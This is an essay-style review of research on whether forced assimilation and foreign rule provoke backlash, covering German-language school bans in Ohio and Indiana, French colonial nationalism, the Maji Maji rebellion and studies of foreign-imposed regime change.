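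Before World War I, Germans were the largest immigrant group in the United States, and other Americans generally considered them patriotic and quick to assimilate. German-Americans also had a large network of private schools, mostly religious, that taught in German. Cincinnati and Indianapolis offered half a day of German instruction in some public schools. After the United States entered the war in 1917, mobs attacked German-Americans and legislators targeted their language. By 1923, 23 states had restricted the use or teaching of foreign languages in elementary schools. Ohio and Indiana singled out German in 1919, and their bans covered private schools too. The Supreme Court ended such restrictions on private schools in 1923.

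Michigan and Kentucky, which border Ohio and Indiana, passed no language law. Fouka took American-born men with German parents who lived in counties along these borders in 1920, and traced about 14,600 of them to the 1930 or 1940 census. Some had been of school age during the bans, while others had already left school. She compared the gap between younger and older men in Ohio and Indiana with the same gap in Michigan and Kentucky.

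Men who had been of school age under a ban later gave their own children more German names. The effect was roughly the difference between naming a son Ted and naming him Adelbert. For military service, Fouka used a separate sample of 897 men from the four states who had German parents and joined the Army between 1940 and 1942. Those exposed to a ban were about 7 percentage points less likely to have volunteered rather than been drafted, a big difference given that only about 13 per cent of the younger men volunteered. The difference shrinks to about 4 points if each state is allowed its own trend over time. Men with Italian parents, who had few ethnic schools to lose, showed no such decline.

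The result for marriage is weaker. Exposed men were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry a woman of German descent, but only after Fouka adjusted for the size of each state's population and its German community. When she assigned the laws to states and age groups at random, an effect this large appeared about 18 per cent of the time.

The effect on names was stronger in counties where Germans were a smaller share of the population, as the model predicts. It was also stronger in counties with more Lutherans, whose churches were especially attached to German as the language of their faith.

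Another test compares men with two German parents to men with only a German father. *Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000), an earlier paper by Bisin and Verdier, assumes that couples who share an identity pass it on more effectively than mixed couples. In Fouka's data, men exposed to the ban who had a German father and a non-German mother chose slightly less German names for their children, so on this measure the ban seems to have widened the difference between the two kinds of family. But these men also volunteered less, by about as much as men with two German parents, which doesn't fit the assumption as well.

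Because the comparison covers only four states, any other change that affected schoolchildren in Ohio and Indiana but not in the neighboring states could produce the same pattern. Wartime hostility is the most obvious alternative explanation. Fouka replies that campaigners in Michigan fought just as hard for a ban and failed for largely accidental reasons. The bans also didn't shorten these men's schooling, so poor education is an unlikely explanation.

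### Was it the parents?

Fouka's main results concern what the men did as adults. A boy could have come to resent the ban without his parents' influence, because the campaign against German was itself insulting. A 1915 American Defense League pamphlet called the language "not fit to teach clean and pure American boys and girls."

Fouka (2023), in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, offers more direct evidence than baby names of how families responded. She compares places with and without a language law on the change in day-school and Sunday-school enrolment between 1916 and 1921, and on the share of church services held in German. She takes the Sunday-school figures and the services as signs that parents were making up for what the schools no longer taught. But pastors ran the Sunday schools and chose the language of the services, so both measures may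 reflect the clergy's choices as much as the parents'.

Fouka's own model also allows for the influence of a child's friends. It divides the minority into mainstream families, which want to assimilate, and oppositional families, which want to stay German. Oppositional parents choose how strongly German to make their child, and acting German is more rewarding for a child whose friends are strongly German too. When a ban makes these parents try harder, each family's effort makes the others' more worthwhile.

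This lowers the level of parental effort above which a ban backfires. The threshold is one half in the simpler model and (1 − *bm*)/(2 − *bm*) in Fouka's, where *m* is the chance that an oppositional child is paired with a mainstream role model at school and *b* measures how much friends matter. If *bm* is 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. Mainstream parents put less effort into keeping their children German than oppositional parents do, so the model also predicts that a ban widens the gap between the two kinds of family.

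The bans did succeed in reducing the teaching of German. Most church schools did not resume teaching it after the Supreme Court's ruling, and the number of high-school students learning it never returned to its pre-war level. German-Americans apparently became more attached to being German while losing the language.

### Cases where assimilation worked or did very little

Lleras-Muney and Shertzer (2015), in *Did the Americanization Movement Succeed?*, studied English-only school laws across the United States and found that they had little effect. The laws modestly improved literacy among some foreign-born children, mainly those who lived in cities or whose parents knew no English. They had no effect on the children's later wages, citizenship or Army service.

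Both studies could be right. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer examined immigrants of many nationalities, most of whom had nothing like the German school network, while Fouka examined American-born sons of two German parents. Serving in the Army is also a weaker sign of loyalty than volunteering, because people could be drafted against their will. An average near zero could hide some families who assimilated faster and others who resisted. The laws may also have had little effect because immigrant children were Americanising quickly without them, as Warren infers in *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration*, a short comparison of the two papers. At the least, the contrast suggests that Fouka's result applies to certain minorities rather than to assimilation in general.

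France is the standard example of successful forced assimilation. In the nineteenth century many of its people spoke Breton, Occitan or another regional language, and compulsory schooling helped turn their descendants into French speakers who thought of themselves as French. Fouka counts this as a success but notes that even the most effective school reforms met strong resistance. She also lists failures, including Prussia's attempt to Germanise its schools and the secularisation of education in Turkey.

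She concludes that assimilation through schools works better when the goal is attainable, the majority identity brings large benefits and the state enforces its rules strictly. The simple model holds most of these conditions fixed. If a peasant's son could get a government job by learning French, his parents had a reason to care less about Breton, which lowers *V*. Strict enforcement can make resistance harder. Duration probably mattered too, since the French state kept up the pressure for generations, whereas the bans in Ohio and Indiana lasted about four years.

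Strictness may be the least certain item on the list. *Popular Backlash to Language Assimilation Regimes*, a dissertation, argues that harsher language restrictions increase backlash, and that its intensity depends partly on whether the state also excludes the minority from politics and the economy. It covers South Tyroleans in Italy, Amazigh in Algeria, Azerbaijanis in Iran, Mayans in Mexico and Anglophones in Cameroon. It adds that governments run by the dominant language group tend to overestimate how willingly minorities will assimilate. The two views are compatible if strict rules work when the people who comply get something for it. A French-speaking Breton could become a schoolteacher, but a minority that learns the state's language and still can't get jobs has much less reason to cooperate.

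### Why do groups mobilise if arguments seldom backfire?

Experiments give little support to a popular psychological explanation of backlash, that telling people they are wrong makes them hold their beliefs more firmly. If this effect were common, any attempt to spread values by persuasion would tend to backfire.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three experiments with almost 4,000 Americans, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They measured participants' views, then randomly assigned them to see evidence or arguments for one side or the other. Of the 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the information. For example, supporters of a higher minimum wage who watched two videos against it wanted a wage about $1.70 an hour lower than supporters who saw one video from each side. Even in the gun-control experiment,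 which began ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, supporters of stricter laws became less likely to favour them after seeing evidence that such laws don't work.

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) tested factual corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people, and no correction backfired. Guess and Coppock also cite research by Bishin and colleagues that found no backlash in American public opinion against advances in gay rights.

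Yet the sepoys mutinied, the Kikuyu left the missions and Iranians overthrew the shah. These events conflict with the experiments less than they seem to. People in those cases were reacting to what governments did to them, while the experiments only tested reactions to information. The transmission model also shows that an identity can grow stronger without anyone's opinions moving away from those the government promotes. In the example with a *V* of 0.9, parents care exactly as much after the schools close as they did before, but they put more effort into passing on their identity.

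The same distinction between caring and acting helps explain what organisers do. In a hypothetical town, 3,000 people dislike a foreign power's reforms but only 30 do anything about it. A persuasion campaign wins over 200 of the 3,000, but a preacher alarmed by the campaign persuades a tenth of the remaining 2,800 to join a boycott. A pollster would say the campaign had worked, but the foreign power would face 280 active opponents instead of 30. Experiments like Guess and Coppock's would detect the change in opinion but miss the rise in active opposition. They also measure averages, so they could miss a small minority whose views hardened, which is enough to start a movement.

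German-Americans had organisers of this kind in their Lutheran and Catholic churches. In 1889 Wisconsin passed the Bennett Law, which had a similar aim to the later bans. Lutherans and Catholics there fought it, and the state repealed it in 1891. Lutheran and Catholic churches also fought campaigns to ban German in Ohio, where the churches lost, and in Michigan, where no ban passed. Parents who resent a school law can teach their children some German at home, but a church can hire teachers, raise money and bargain with politicians. *Cultural Transmission and Religion*, a chapter that extends Bisin and Verdier's approach, treats religious leaders and institutions as actors who deliberately shape what the next generation believes. Politicians also shape beliefs deliberately, and they may gain from the conflict itself, as some did in Uganda.

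Organisers seem to be the best-supported explanation, since almost every large movement in the earlier cases had them. But they can't explain everything, because an organiser needs people who already care. Organisers who failed also leave fewer records, which makes the successful ones look more powerful than they were.

People may also react differently to a threat to their status than to simple disagreement. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) asked Americans which political issue mattered most to them and had a language model write an argument against each person's position. Civil arguments, even passionate ones, left people's views the same or more moderate. In one experiment they weakened support by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers then tested emotionally charged attacks, such as telling someone who favoured free public college that it was time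 to "stop expecting handouts." These attacks made people's positions more extreme and made them readier to defend those positions in public. When Velez and Liu repeated the experiment, positions again became more extreme, but people were not clearly readier to defend them. The effects were small, but they appeared on the issues people cared about most, which earlier studies had not singled out. Some participants in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) also became more set in their views when a chatbot appealed to values opposed to their own.

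This agrees with Snyder's view that shame provokes more anger than guilt does, and with Terman's finding that foreign criticism of the United States made Americans less willing to act on human rights. It would also help explain Fouka's results, since the bans on German came with a campaign of contempt for Germans. But contempt doesn't always produce backlash. French schoolteachers often humiliated children for speaking Breton or Occitan, yet both languages declined.

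The last possible explanation is that forced assimilation gives people someone to blame. German-Americans were steadily assimilating before 1917, but nobody in particular was responsible. The bans on German were specific laws that legislators had voted for, so people who regretted losing the language could oppose both the laws and the legislators. A pledge that a missionary asks churchgoers to sign, or a law that grants immunity to foreign soldiers, also gives people something specific to oppose. Gradual change through trade or fashion usually doesn't, even if it eventually changes more.

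The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. A ban is faster and more forceful than gradual change, and it also has someone identifiable behind it. None of these studies separates the three differences. Lyon's experiment in Uganda counts somewhat against the idea, because participants rejected messages in favour of gay rights whether they came from African or Western sources. But those messages only asked people to change their minds, and having someone to blame may matter more when that person has already taken something away.

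## Did resistance grow in proportion to imposition?

Adria Lawrence, who studies the French empire, argues in *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism* (2013) that foreign rule produced far less resistance than historians have often assumed. Organising against the French was dangerous, long periods passed with little nationalist activity, and many political leaders in the colonies wanted something other than independence. As examples of the view that foreign rule is bound to produce resistance, she cites Roger Owen, a historian of the Middle East, who wrote that imperial rule "cannot help but generate the nationalist forces" that later drive it out, and Charles de Gaulle, who suggested in his memoirs that France had itself taught its colonies to want self-rule.

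The proportionality hypothesis is more useful because it at least predicts where resistance should be strongest. But rival hypotheses fit many of the same cases.

### Four possible patterns

If resistance grows in proportion to imposition, a power that doubles its demands should face about twice as much resistance, whatever the demands are. The most heavily taxed and most thoroughly reformed provinces should be the most rebellious, and they should calm down when the ruler reduces the demands.

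People might instead tolerate taxes, conscription and new courts, but resist fiercely once a power interfered even slightly with something they held sacred. The rebellion of 1857 and the Kikuyu circumcision dispute suggest such a threshold, but it remains a hypothesis drawn from a few cases. Testing it also requires evidence from before the conflict that people held the practice sacred, such as the Jewish scriptures.

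Resistance might also rise with imposition and then fall, as repression begins to outweigh anger. Suppose imposition, *I*, runs from 0 to 10, grievance equals *I*, and the share of aggrieved people who can still act falls steadily from all to none over that range. Resistance is then *I*(1 − *I*/10), which is 1.6 when *I* is 2, 2.5 when it is 5, and 1.6 again when it is 8. A lightly ruled province and a brutally ruled one would look equally calm. Resistance would be concentrated in places the ruler only half controlled, and the brutally ruled province might revolt if the soldiers left.

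Finally, resistance might depend mainly on exclusion and opportunity. Exclusion means the dominant power refuses its subjects equal standing in the system it has built. An opportunity might be a military defeat, a departing garrison or a quarrel among the people who normally keep order. If both are necessary, a power that treated people as equals could remake a society thoroughly and meet little resistance, while one that changed much less but excluded people would be in danger whenever its control slipped.

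These patterns can combine. For example, people might be angry because of an offence against something they hold sacred, but rebel in a particular year because a garrison has left. The amount of imposition should be a ruler's main worry only if the proportionality hypothesis is right.

### Refusing equality in the French empire

In late 1945, while deputies in Paris drafted a new constitution, people in the French colonies wanted very different things. Ho Chi Minh had just declared Vietnam independent, and a new Moroccan party was organising demonstrations for independence. Politicians from Martinique, Guadeloupe, Guiana and Réunion wanted their territories to become ordinary French departments. Léopold Senghor, a deputy from Senegal, wanted Africans to have the political rights of French citizens while keeping their own cultures.

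Lawrence argues that the demand for equality was an alternative to nationalism, not just an early stage of it. Reformers complained that France didn't apply its democratic principles in the colonies, while nationalists complained that French rule was foreign. She classifies movements by what they said they wanted, because nobody can now measure how people privately felt. On her account, activists turned to independence when and where France had refused them equality. Few people called for independence where France granted political rights, as it did in the four territories that wanted to become departments and in Polynesia, New Caledonia and parts of Senegal.

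Martinique and Morocco are a problem for the hypothesis that resistance grew in proportion to imposition. France had ruled Martinique for three centuries and given it French law, schools and language. Morocco became a protectorate only in 1912, and it kept its sultan and its Islamic courts. If resistance depended on how much of a society France had remade, Martinique should have rebelled more than Morocco, yet it rebelled less. But most people in Martinique were descended from Africans whom the French had enslaved and brought there, so they had no earlier state on the island to restore.

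Exclusion can explain what people demanded, but it had lasted for decades in most colonies, so it can't explain why they demonstrated in one year rather than another. Lawrence attributes the timing to breakdowns in French control, caused by war or by France's own decision to hand power to local politicians. Paul MacDonald's review of her book, in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18* (McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015), highlights her comparison of colonies during the Second World War. Nationalist outbursts occurred in nine of the eleven French colonies occupied by foreign forces and in none of the twenty-one that stayed under French control.

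If nine outbursts had been distributed at random among these 32 colonies, the chance of all nine occurring in the eleven occupied ones would be about one in half a million. This figure overstates the evidence because the colonies were not independent of one another. Japan, for example, occupied the whole of Indochina. Occupying armies also took food and labour, so people in the occupied colonies may have had new grievances as well as a new opportunity. Still, if resistance simply grew with the weight of the colonial power's own rule, it is hard to explain why the outbursts occurred where that rule was weakest.

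Lawrence also used French archives to record nationalist events in Morocco month by month from 1934 to 1956. These events were more likely when something had disrupted French authority, and at those times activists preferred large demonstrations to strikes, shop closures or meetings. In settled periods, activists often used religious or secular holidays as cover, so that the authorities were less likely to react. Protest in Morocco also tended to coincide with nationalist protests and grants of autonomy elsewhere in the French empire, but those events don't fully account for it.

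In November 1942 French administrators reported that Moroccans' attachment to France was "deeper and more sincere than ever". American troops landed in Morocco that month, and just over a year later mass demonstrations for independence broke out. French rule is unlikely to have become so much more burdensome in that time. More likely, the administrators had mistaken a lack of open protest for attachment to France.

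### What Lawrence's critics say

MacDonald points out that the territories where equality seems to have worked were small and mostly had long histories of French rule. They may therefore be a poor guide to Algeria or Vietnam. He also notes that French concessions led to further demands. In 1946 France promised people in many colonies a form of citizenship, and in 1956 it gave African territories assemblies elected by universal suffrage. Perhaps only full equality would have satisfied the colonies' people, and an empire run on that basis might not have held together for long.

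Lawrence replies that people who win some rights in a democracy normally ask for more. Her argument depends on the fact that they kept asking for equality, rather than independence, as long as they were making progress. She does not claim that equality would have saved the empire.

Harris Mylonas, the other reviewer, suggests that France may have granted equality to places that were unlikely to become nationalist anyway. A small island was easy to include, and if it depended on France for its security, it had less reason to leave. Lawrence answers that the French did not base these decisions on how much nationalist resistance they expected. Her better evidence comes from Senegal, where France gave citizenship to the inhabitants of four towns and withheld it from other Senegalese. She can also see what happened there when France granted equality and then took it away. Comparisons within Senegal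 avoid many of the differences between colonies, though the four towns were ports that had dealt with France for centuries and were not typical of the colony.

Mylonas also asks why disappointed reformers chose nationalism over communism, pan-Arabism or some kind of federation. Lawrence says many of them considered a federation. But France held its African elections territory by territory, which made each territory the natural place to compete for power. Mylonas studies the Balkans, where foreign states often sponsored nationalist movements, and he thinks Lawrence pays too little attention to outside help. She accepts that it mattered, but has found no international change that explains the timing better than the breakdowns do.

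The British empire may be the hardest test for Lawrence's theory. MacDonald observes that India stayed under British control throughout the war, yet mass nationalist protest followed immediately afterwards. In Malaya, which Japan did occupy, Britain quickly restored its authority and calmed nationalist demands with constitutional concessions. Lawrence replies that nationalists did mobilise in Malaya after the Japanese invasion, and that the French also regained control after nationalist risings in Algeria and Madagascar. India's movement began well before the war, and she allows that an existing movement can continue without a breakdown in control.

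The reply about Malaya is convincing, but the reply about India narrows her theory. If an established movement no longer needs a breakdown, the theory explains only how mass nationalism starts. Yet Gandhi's first national campaign of non-cooperation began in 1920, when Britain had just won a war and was in firm control. She could answer that Britain was about to hand some provincial powers to elected Indians, which resembles the French decision to share power in 1956. However, if both defeat and reform count as breakdowns, few periods in a large empire's history will lack one.

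Lawrence has good evidence that the level of imposition did not trigger nationalist protest in the French colonies. Her evidence that exclusion caused the demand for independence is weaker, because France included too few people to compare with those it excluded.

### The Maji Maji rebellion

From 1905 to 1907, people in the south of German East Africa, in what is now Tanzania, fought against the colonial government. Their rising became known as Maji Maji, from the Swahili word for water, because the fighters used a water-based medicine that they believed would protect them from bullets.

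In *Extraction and Violent Resistance in the Early Phases of State Building* (2016), De Juan used historical data from the colony to test whether people rebelled where the Germans demanded the most taxes, labour and natural resources. He found that extraction and resistance did go together, but that the effect depended on the kind of extraction. Heavier demands in areas the Germans already held caused resentment without driving the rebellion. The extension of German authority, which threatened the interests of local elites, drove it. GIGA, the institute that published an earlier version, gave its summary the only partly accurate heading *Economic Exploitation as the Cause of Rebellion* (2015).

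The result may reflect who could organise a war. Headmen in districts the Germans were just entering still had followers and stood to lose their positions, while those in districts the Germans had governed for ten years had probably already lost much of their power or come to an arrangement with them. This might also help explain why most mass resistance to Rome came in the first fifty years of its rule.

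Some of the violence may not have been backlash against the Germans. Becker, in *Traders, 'Big Men' and Prophets*, traces the rebellion in the south-east partly to tensions that grew out of trade and warfare in the later nineteenth century. Local leaders had their own ambitions, and people also opposed the growing power of African elites from the coast. She considers the medicine crucial for mobilising people. That gives religion an important role, but a different one from the role the threshold hypothesis predicts, because it helped people to organise whether or not the Germans had violated anything sacred.

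### Does changing more of a country's government cause more resistance?

Overthrowing another country's government is a severe imposition, and states have done it often enough for political scientists to compare cases statistically. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023) concludes that such overthrows make civil war more likely in the target country. Downes's data cover about 120 cases between 1816 and 2008, according to a note on the book from PRIO, an Oslo peace research institute. Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous* reports that he found civil war followed within ten years in a third of them. His earlier essay, which Bunk carries as *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, put the figure at more than 40 per cent. *The regime change temptation in Venezuela* (Downes and O'Rourke 2025) adds that nearly half of leaders installed by outsiders later lose power by force.

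These rates alone don't show how much of the violence foreign intervention caused, since states often intervene in countries that are already unstable. They also don't show whether bigger changes provoke more resistance, as the proportionality hypothesis predicts. Some overthrows remove only a leader, while others also replace the constitution and government institutions.

The research conflicts on whether replacing institutions is more dangerous than replacing only the leader. Peic and Reiter (2010), in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, found that an overthrow caused civil war almost only when it followed a war between states and also changed political institutions. Reiter (2011), in *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change*, reports that an overthrow after such a war made civil war eight times more likely. These findings seem to support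 the idea that deeper changes provoke more resistance, whereas Downes, according to PRIO, found that replacing only the leader was particularly likely to lead to civil war, the leader's violent removal or conflict with the intervening state.

The two studies cover different periods, and Peic and Reiter looked for effects over five years, while Downes's figures cover ten. Peic and Reiter's result for institutions is also somewhat fragile, because they found no significant relationship with civil war when they used another research team's measure of institutional change. So the statistics don't establish that a power provokes more violence by imposing more change.

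Scholars agree more about what happens when a state collapses. Reiter describes how a war can wreck the capital, disband the army and remove the officials who keep water and electricity running, which angers people and leaves nobody to stop them from rebelling. Downes stresses that a defeated army may scatter into the countryside with its weapons. Both accounts fit the contrast between Iraq and Japan and support the view that opportunity matters a great deal to whether people resist.

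Downes's essay also describes people whom an overthrow harms directly. In Guatemala, the leaders the United States backed after 1954 reversed a land reform that had given peasants land from large estates. Army officers later resented a decision to let the CIA train Cuban exiles in the country, and a rebellion began in 1960. Here the imposition plainly added to the grievances, though the officers' complaints were very different from those of peasants who had lost land.

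#### Occupation troops

In a study with Peic, Reiter could not confirm that occupation troops raise the risk of civil war, although he writes that few things are more likely than foreign soldiers to make a population support an insurgency. The troops may still anger people but also deter them from fighting, so that the two effects cancel out, as the rise-and-fall pattern would predict at moderate levels of force. Interveners also decide where to leave troops, and presumably consider how much trouble they expect.

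Civil war is also a poor measure of resistance to an occupier. In one check, Peic and Reiter added countries that foreign powers had occupied or annexed around the time of the Second World War, including Poland, Norway, Greece and Ethiopia. They counted a civil war as starting in only one of the added cases, Yugoslavia. Their count therefore misses the resistance in Poland, where one of the largest underground movements in Europe fought the Germans for two months in Warsaw in 1944.

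#### Elections and institutions

In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes (2013) studied seventy overthrows from the twentieth century to see whether the target countries became more democratic. Sponsoring elections or other democratic reforms had little success in countries without favourable conditions like Japan's.

Monten and Downes measure the adoption of democracy rather than resistance to it, but their results bear on whether backlash limits what a power can gain by pushing harder. If backlash grew faster than imposition, interveners who rebuilt institutions should have done worse than those who only replaced a leader. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, notes that the simple comparison shows the opposite, with democratic reforms followed by more democracy. The link weakens when Monten and Downes compare each target with similar countries that were not invaded. It is then significant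 only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong up to one time in ten.

Peceny also thinks the choice of cases may matter. The data leave out interventions to settle civil wars, such as the Dayton agreement on Bosnia, and American pressure on allies such as El Salvador in the 1980s, because nobody removed the country's leader. Including these cases might make intervention look more successful. The data also leave out failed attempts to overthrow governments, and including those would probably make it look less successful. The safest conclusion is that democratic reforms seldom succeed in unpromising countries, and that nobody has shown they fail because people resent them.

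In 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. His successor, Delcy Rodríguez, soon began to normalise relations with the United States, according to ACLED's *Iran may be a turning point for US regime change objectives*. She had been his vice-president, so at first the operation changed the leader far more than the institutions. Whether it turned out as badly as Downes's findings suggest won't be known for years.

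### Why simple comparisons mislead

The most direct test of the proportionality hypothesis could easily give the wrong answer. It would rank places by how much a foreign power imposed and check whether those ranked highest rebelled more.

People need a chance to rebel as well as a reason. Suppose resistance equals grievance multiplied by opportunity. A lightly governed province with a grievance of 2 and an opportunity of 0.9 would have resistance of 1.8, while a harshly governed one with a grievance of 6 and an opportunity of 0.1 would have only 0.6. A researcher who ignored opportunity would wrongly conclude that harsh government makes people content.

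Garfias and Sellars (2018), in *When State Building Backfires*, used data on drought to separate the two in Mexico between the late eighteenth century and its war of independence. Drought makes peasants desperate, but no government causes it. For a given level of grievance, peasants were more likely to revolt, and revolts were more likely to spread, where the elite was divided. The Spanish crown's efforts to centralise taxation contributed to these divisions. As in German East Africa, much depended on local elites. In Mexico they normally kept order in the countryside, and quarrels with the central government weakened their efforts to do so. A centralising reform can therefore lead to a peasant revolt even if the peasants don't care about the reform.

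Deterred resistance also leaves little record. The economist Timur Kuran has argued that people who dislike a regime hide their dislike until hiding it becomes worse for them than acting. In a hypothetical village of ten people, one will rebel alone, another will join once one person has rebelled, a third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up rebelling. A second village is identical except that the person who would have joined first is slightly more timid and waits for two others. There, the first villager rebels alone and the police arrest him. The villages are almost equally discontented, but historians would find a mass uprising in one and a minor arrest in the other.

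Kuran's theory would explain why the French were surprised in Morocco. But Lawrence objects that nobody can observe hidden preferences, so the only evidence that people secretly hated a regime may be that they eventually rose against it. Kuran had anticipated this objection and said that his theory would be false if revolutions were predictable. Lawrence answers that other theories also lead us to expect surprises. Her objection is a reason not to assume that every quiet province was secretly hostile, though the private letters and police reports that survive for some colonies can help show what people privately thought.

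Dominant powers also choose where to impose their values. If they hold back where they expect trouble, as Britain did with missionaries in northern Sudan, comparing places with more and less imposition will understate how much resistance imposition causes.

Harsh measures may also follow a revolt. In the oldest example, it may never be clear whether Hadrian banned circumcision before or after the Jews rebelled. The evidence is much better for German East Africa, where Pierskalla, De Juan and Montgomery (2019), in *The Territorial Expansion of the Colonial State*, used colonial yearbooks and maps to trace the government's presence from 1890 to 1909. They found that violent resistance was a prime reason the Germans established themselves in an area. Officials also spread into remote places that promised little revenue, because they wanted to control the whole territory.

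German posts and African revolts would therefore appear close together on a map even if no post had ever provoked a revolt. This also complicates De Juan's earlier result, because people in some of the districts the Germans were entering before 1905 may have already fought them, and so might have been readier than others to join Maji Maji anyway.

### Scoring the earlier cases

The scores below are rough judgements about the main historical cases, and other readers of the same history might score several of them differently. "Imposition" covers how much the dominant power changed or took, including what it did through allies. "Sacredness" is how directly people thought these actions affected their religion or other practices they held sacred.

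| Case | Imposition | Sacredness | Exclusion | Opportunity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Roman provinces, 2nd century | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Boudica's Britain, 60–61 | High | Medium | High | High | High |
| Judaea, 132–135 | Disputed | High | Disputed | Medium | High |
| Northern India, 1857 | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Kikuyu and the missions, 1929–31 | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
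| Iran, 1978–79 | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Japan, 1945–52 | High | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Iraq (Sunni Arabs), 2003–05 | High | Low | High | High | High |

Resistance didn't consistently grow with imposition in these cases. Imposition was high in both Japan and Iraq, but only Iraq saw a revolt. It was medium in both northern India, which rebelled, and the Roman provinces that stayed quiet. The idea that people resist once a power interferes with something sacred doesn't fit all the cases either. The Americans dismantled an imperial cult in Japan and met no revolt, while Sunni Arabs in Iraq fought mainly over power and occupation. Sacredness still seems to affect what people object to, as when Kikuyu left the missions that demanded the pledge.

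Exclusion and opportunity fit the cases best. Where resistance was high, people had usually lost their standing or never had any, and they also had some chance to act. But anyone who scores these cases today knows how they ended, and an opportunity is easier to recognise after someone has used it. In 1977 the shah had a large army, a feared secret police and American support, and few observers would have given Iranians a medium score for opportunity.

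Six of the eight cases were chosen largely because people resisted, so they can't show how often a foreign power shut people out or offended their religion without meeting organised resistance. Finding out would require studying the many districts where officials banned a custom or seized land and nobody organised against them, but historians have had much less reason to write about those.

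## Did backlash stop values from spreading, or only end foreign rule?

Indian nationalists ended British rule but kept a good deal of what the British had introduced. India became a republic on 26 January 1950, twenty years to the day after supporters of Congress first pledged themselves to complete independence. The constitution that took effect that day set up a cabinet government on the British model and reused much of a law Britain had passed for India in 1935.

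In a common account of decolonisation, colonised people learned their rulers' political ideas and used them to demand independence, and winning it completed their European education. A review in boundary 2 online rejects this account because it makes conquest and exploitation look like a favour. The objection is fair, but people can learn from a conqueror without owing thanks, so it is still worth asking how much of the rulers' outlook the new states adopted and how much they changed it.

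### Wilson's phrase in 1919

The best evidence for the common account comes from the end of the First World War, when nationalists in Asia took up US President Woodrow Wilson's language of self-determination. Manela's *Imagining Woodrow Wilson in Asia* explains that the Bolsheviks introduced the phrase into wartime diplomacy before Wilson used it, and that Trotsky demanded the right for Ireland, Egypt, India and Indochina. In January 1918 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, blurred it with "the consent of the governed", and Wilson adopted the term the following month. He meant roughly government by popular consent. He thought it might eventually apply to colonies, but only after gradual reform under foreign guidance, as in the American-ruled Philippines.

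Many readers in Asia took Wilson to mean much more. A nationalist press in India published his speeches as *President Wilson: The Modern Apostle of Freedom*, and a similar collection in Shanghai went through several printings. In December 1918 the Indian National Congress asked the coming peace conference to apply self-determination to India, but Wilson ignored such requests when they conflicted with his allies' interests. China had delegates in Paris, but the conference gave Japan the former German concessions in Shandong. On 4 May 1919 students in Beijing protested in the streets and denounced Wilson as a liar.

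Manela thinks most of these nationalists meant what they said and weren't using Wilson's words only to embarrass the great powers. The Chinese reformer Kang Youwei praised Wilson in a letter to his son-in-law, where he had little reason to pretend, and the Indian poet Rabindranath Tagore wanted to dedicate a book to Wilson. If the nationalists were sincere, they accepted the principle first and turned against the West when it refused to apply that principle to them. Lawrence found a similar sequence in the French empire.

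Wilson was only one cause of the unrest. Gandhi called for passive resistance in March 1919 because Britain had extended the Indian government's emergency powers, which Indians would have resented even without Wilson. The disappointment also left people free to look for the same principle elsewhere. By that summer, both Nehru and the young Mao Zedong were taking an interest in Bolshevism.

### Did anticolonial thinkers adopt self-determination or remake it?

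Getachew (2019), in *Worldmaking after Empire*, disputes that self-determination began as Wilson's principle and then spread to the colonies. In her view, Wilson and the South African statesman Jan Smuts reworked a revolutionary demand to make it compatible with empire. The League of Nations, which they helped design, admitted Ethiopia and Liberia but gave them heavy obligations and limited rights.

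After 1945 a group of African, Caribbean and African American thinkers, including Ghana's first leader, Kwame Nkrumah, set out to make self-determination a human right. They compared empire to slavery, which nobody could defend as a preparation for freedom. In 1960 the United Nations adopted Resolution 1514, which guaranteed self-determination to all peoples, as The New Rambler's *The Long Dialogue between Worldmaking and Empire* notes. Under the resolution, a lack of political or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence, which contradicts Wilson's view. The United States, Britain and France abstained.

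This doesn't seem like a straightforward case of a dominant power's values spreading, since the dominant powers wouldn't vote for it. But Wilson and Nkrumah shared the idea that governments need the consent of the people they govern. That idea spread, and the exception Western governments had made for their colonies stopped being respectable.

Nkrumah and his allies wanted more than independence. Nkrumah and Eric Williams of Trinidad tried to build regional federations in Africa and the Caribbean, with the United States as a model. In the 1970s Michael Manley of Jamaica and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania campaigned for a New International Economic Order that would redistribute wealth between countries. Both projects failed, but the nation-state, the most European part of the programme, survived. Getachew's argument is therefore stronger on what these leaders intended than on what lasted.

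The survival of the nation-state doesn't show that everyone believed in it. Cooper (2014), in *Citizenship between Empire and Nation*, finds that most political leaders in French West Africa wanted a federation with one another and with France. In 1955 Mamadou Dia, later Senegal's first prime minister, called the nation-state an imperialist concept that should give way to a multinational state. In 1960 France and its West African colonies became separate nation-states, an outcome neither side had wanted for most of the period since the Second World War.

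In Politics/Letters' *What Was Decolonization?*, a reviewer doubts that Getachew gets Wilson, Smuts or the League negotiations quite right. Her own account also shows how much anticolonial leaders learned from the West's internal critics, whose arguments against empire spread along with the empires themselves. Manley and Nyerere drew on Harold Laski, a British socialist, and Nkrumah said that no writings had influenced him more than those of Marcus Garvey, the Jamaican who led a Black nationalist movement in the United States.

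### Borrowing from an enemy

In the 1940s George Devereux and Edwin Loeb called adopting an opponent's methods in order to resist its goals "antagonistic acculturation". *Acculturation for Resistance* (Hirano, 2010) describes how this happens. A group that dislikes a stronger one may first try to avoid all contact, as Japan did for over two centuries. If the stronger group can force its way in, continued refusal risks conquest, so the weaker group adopts its enemy's weapons and institutions to defend itself, as Japan's leaders did after the Meiji Restoration of 1868.

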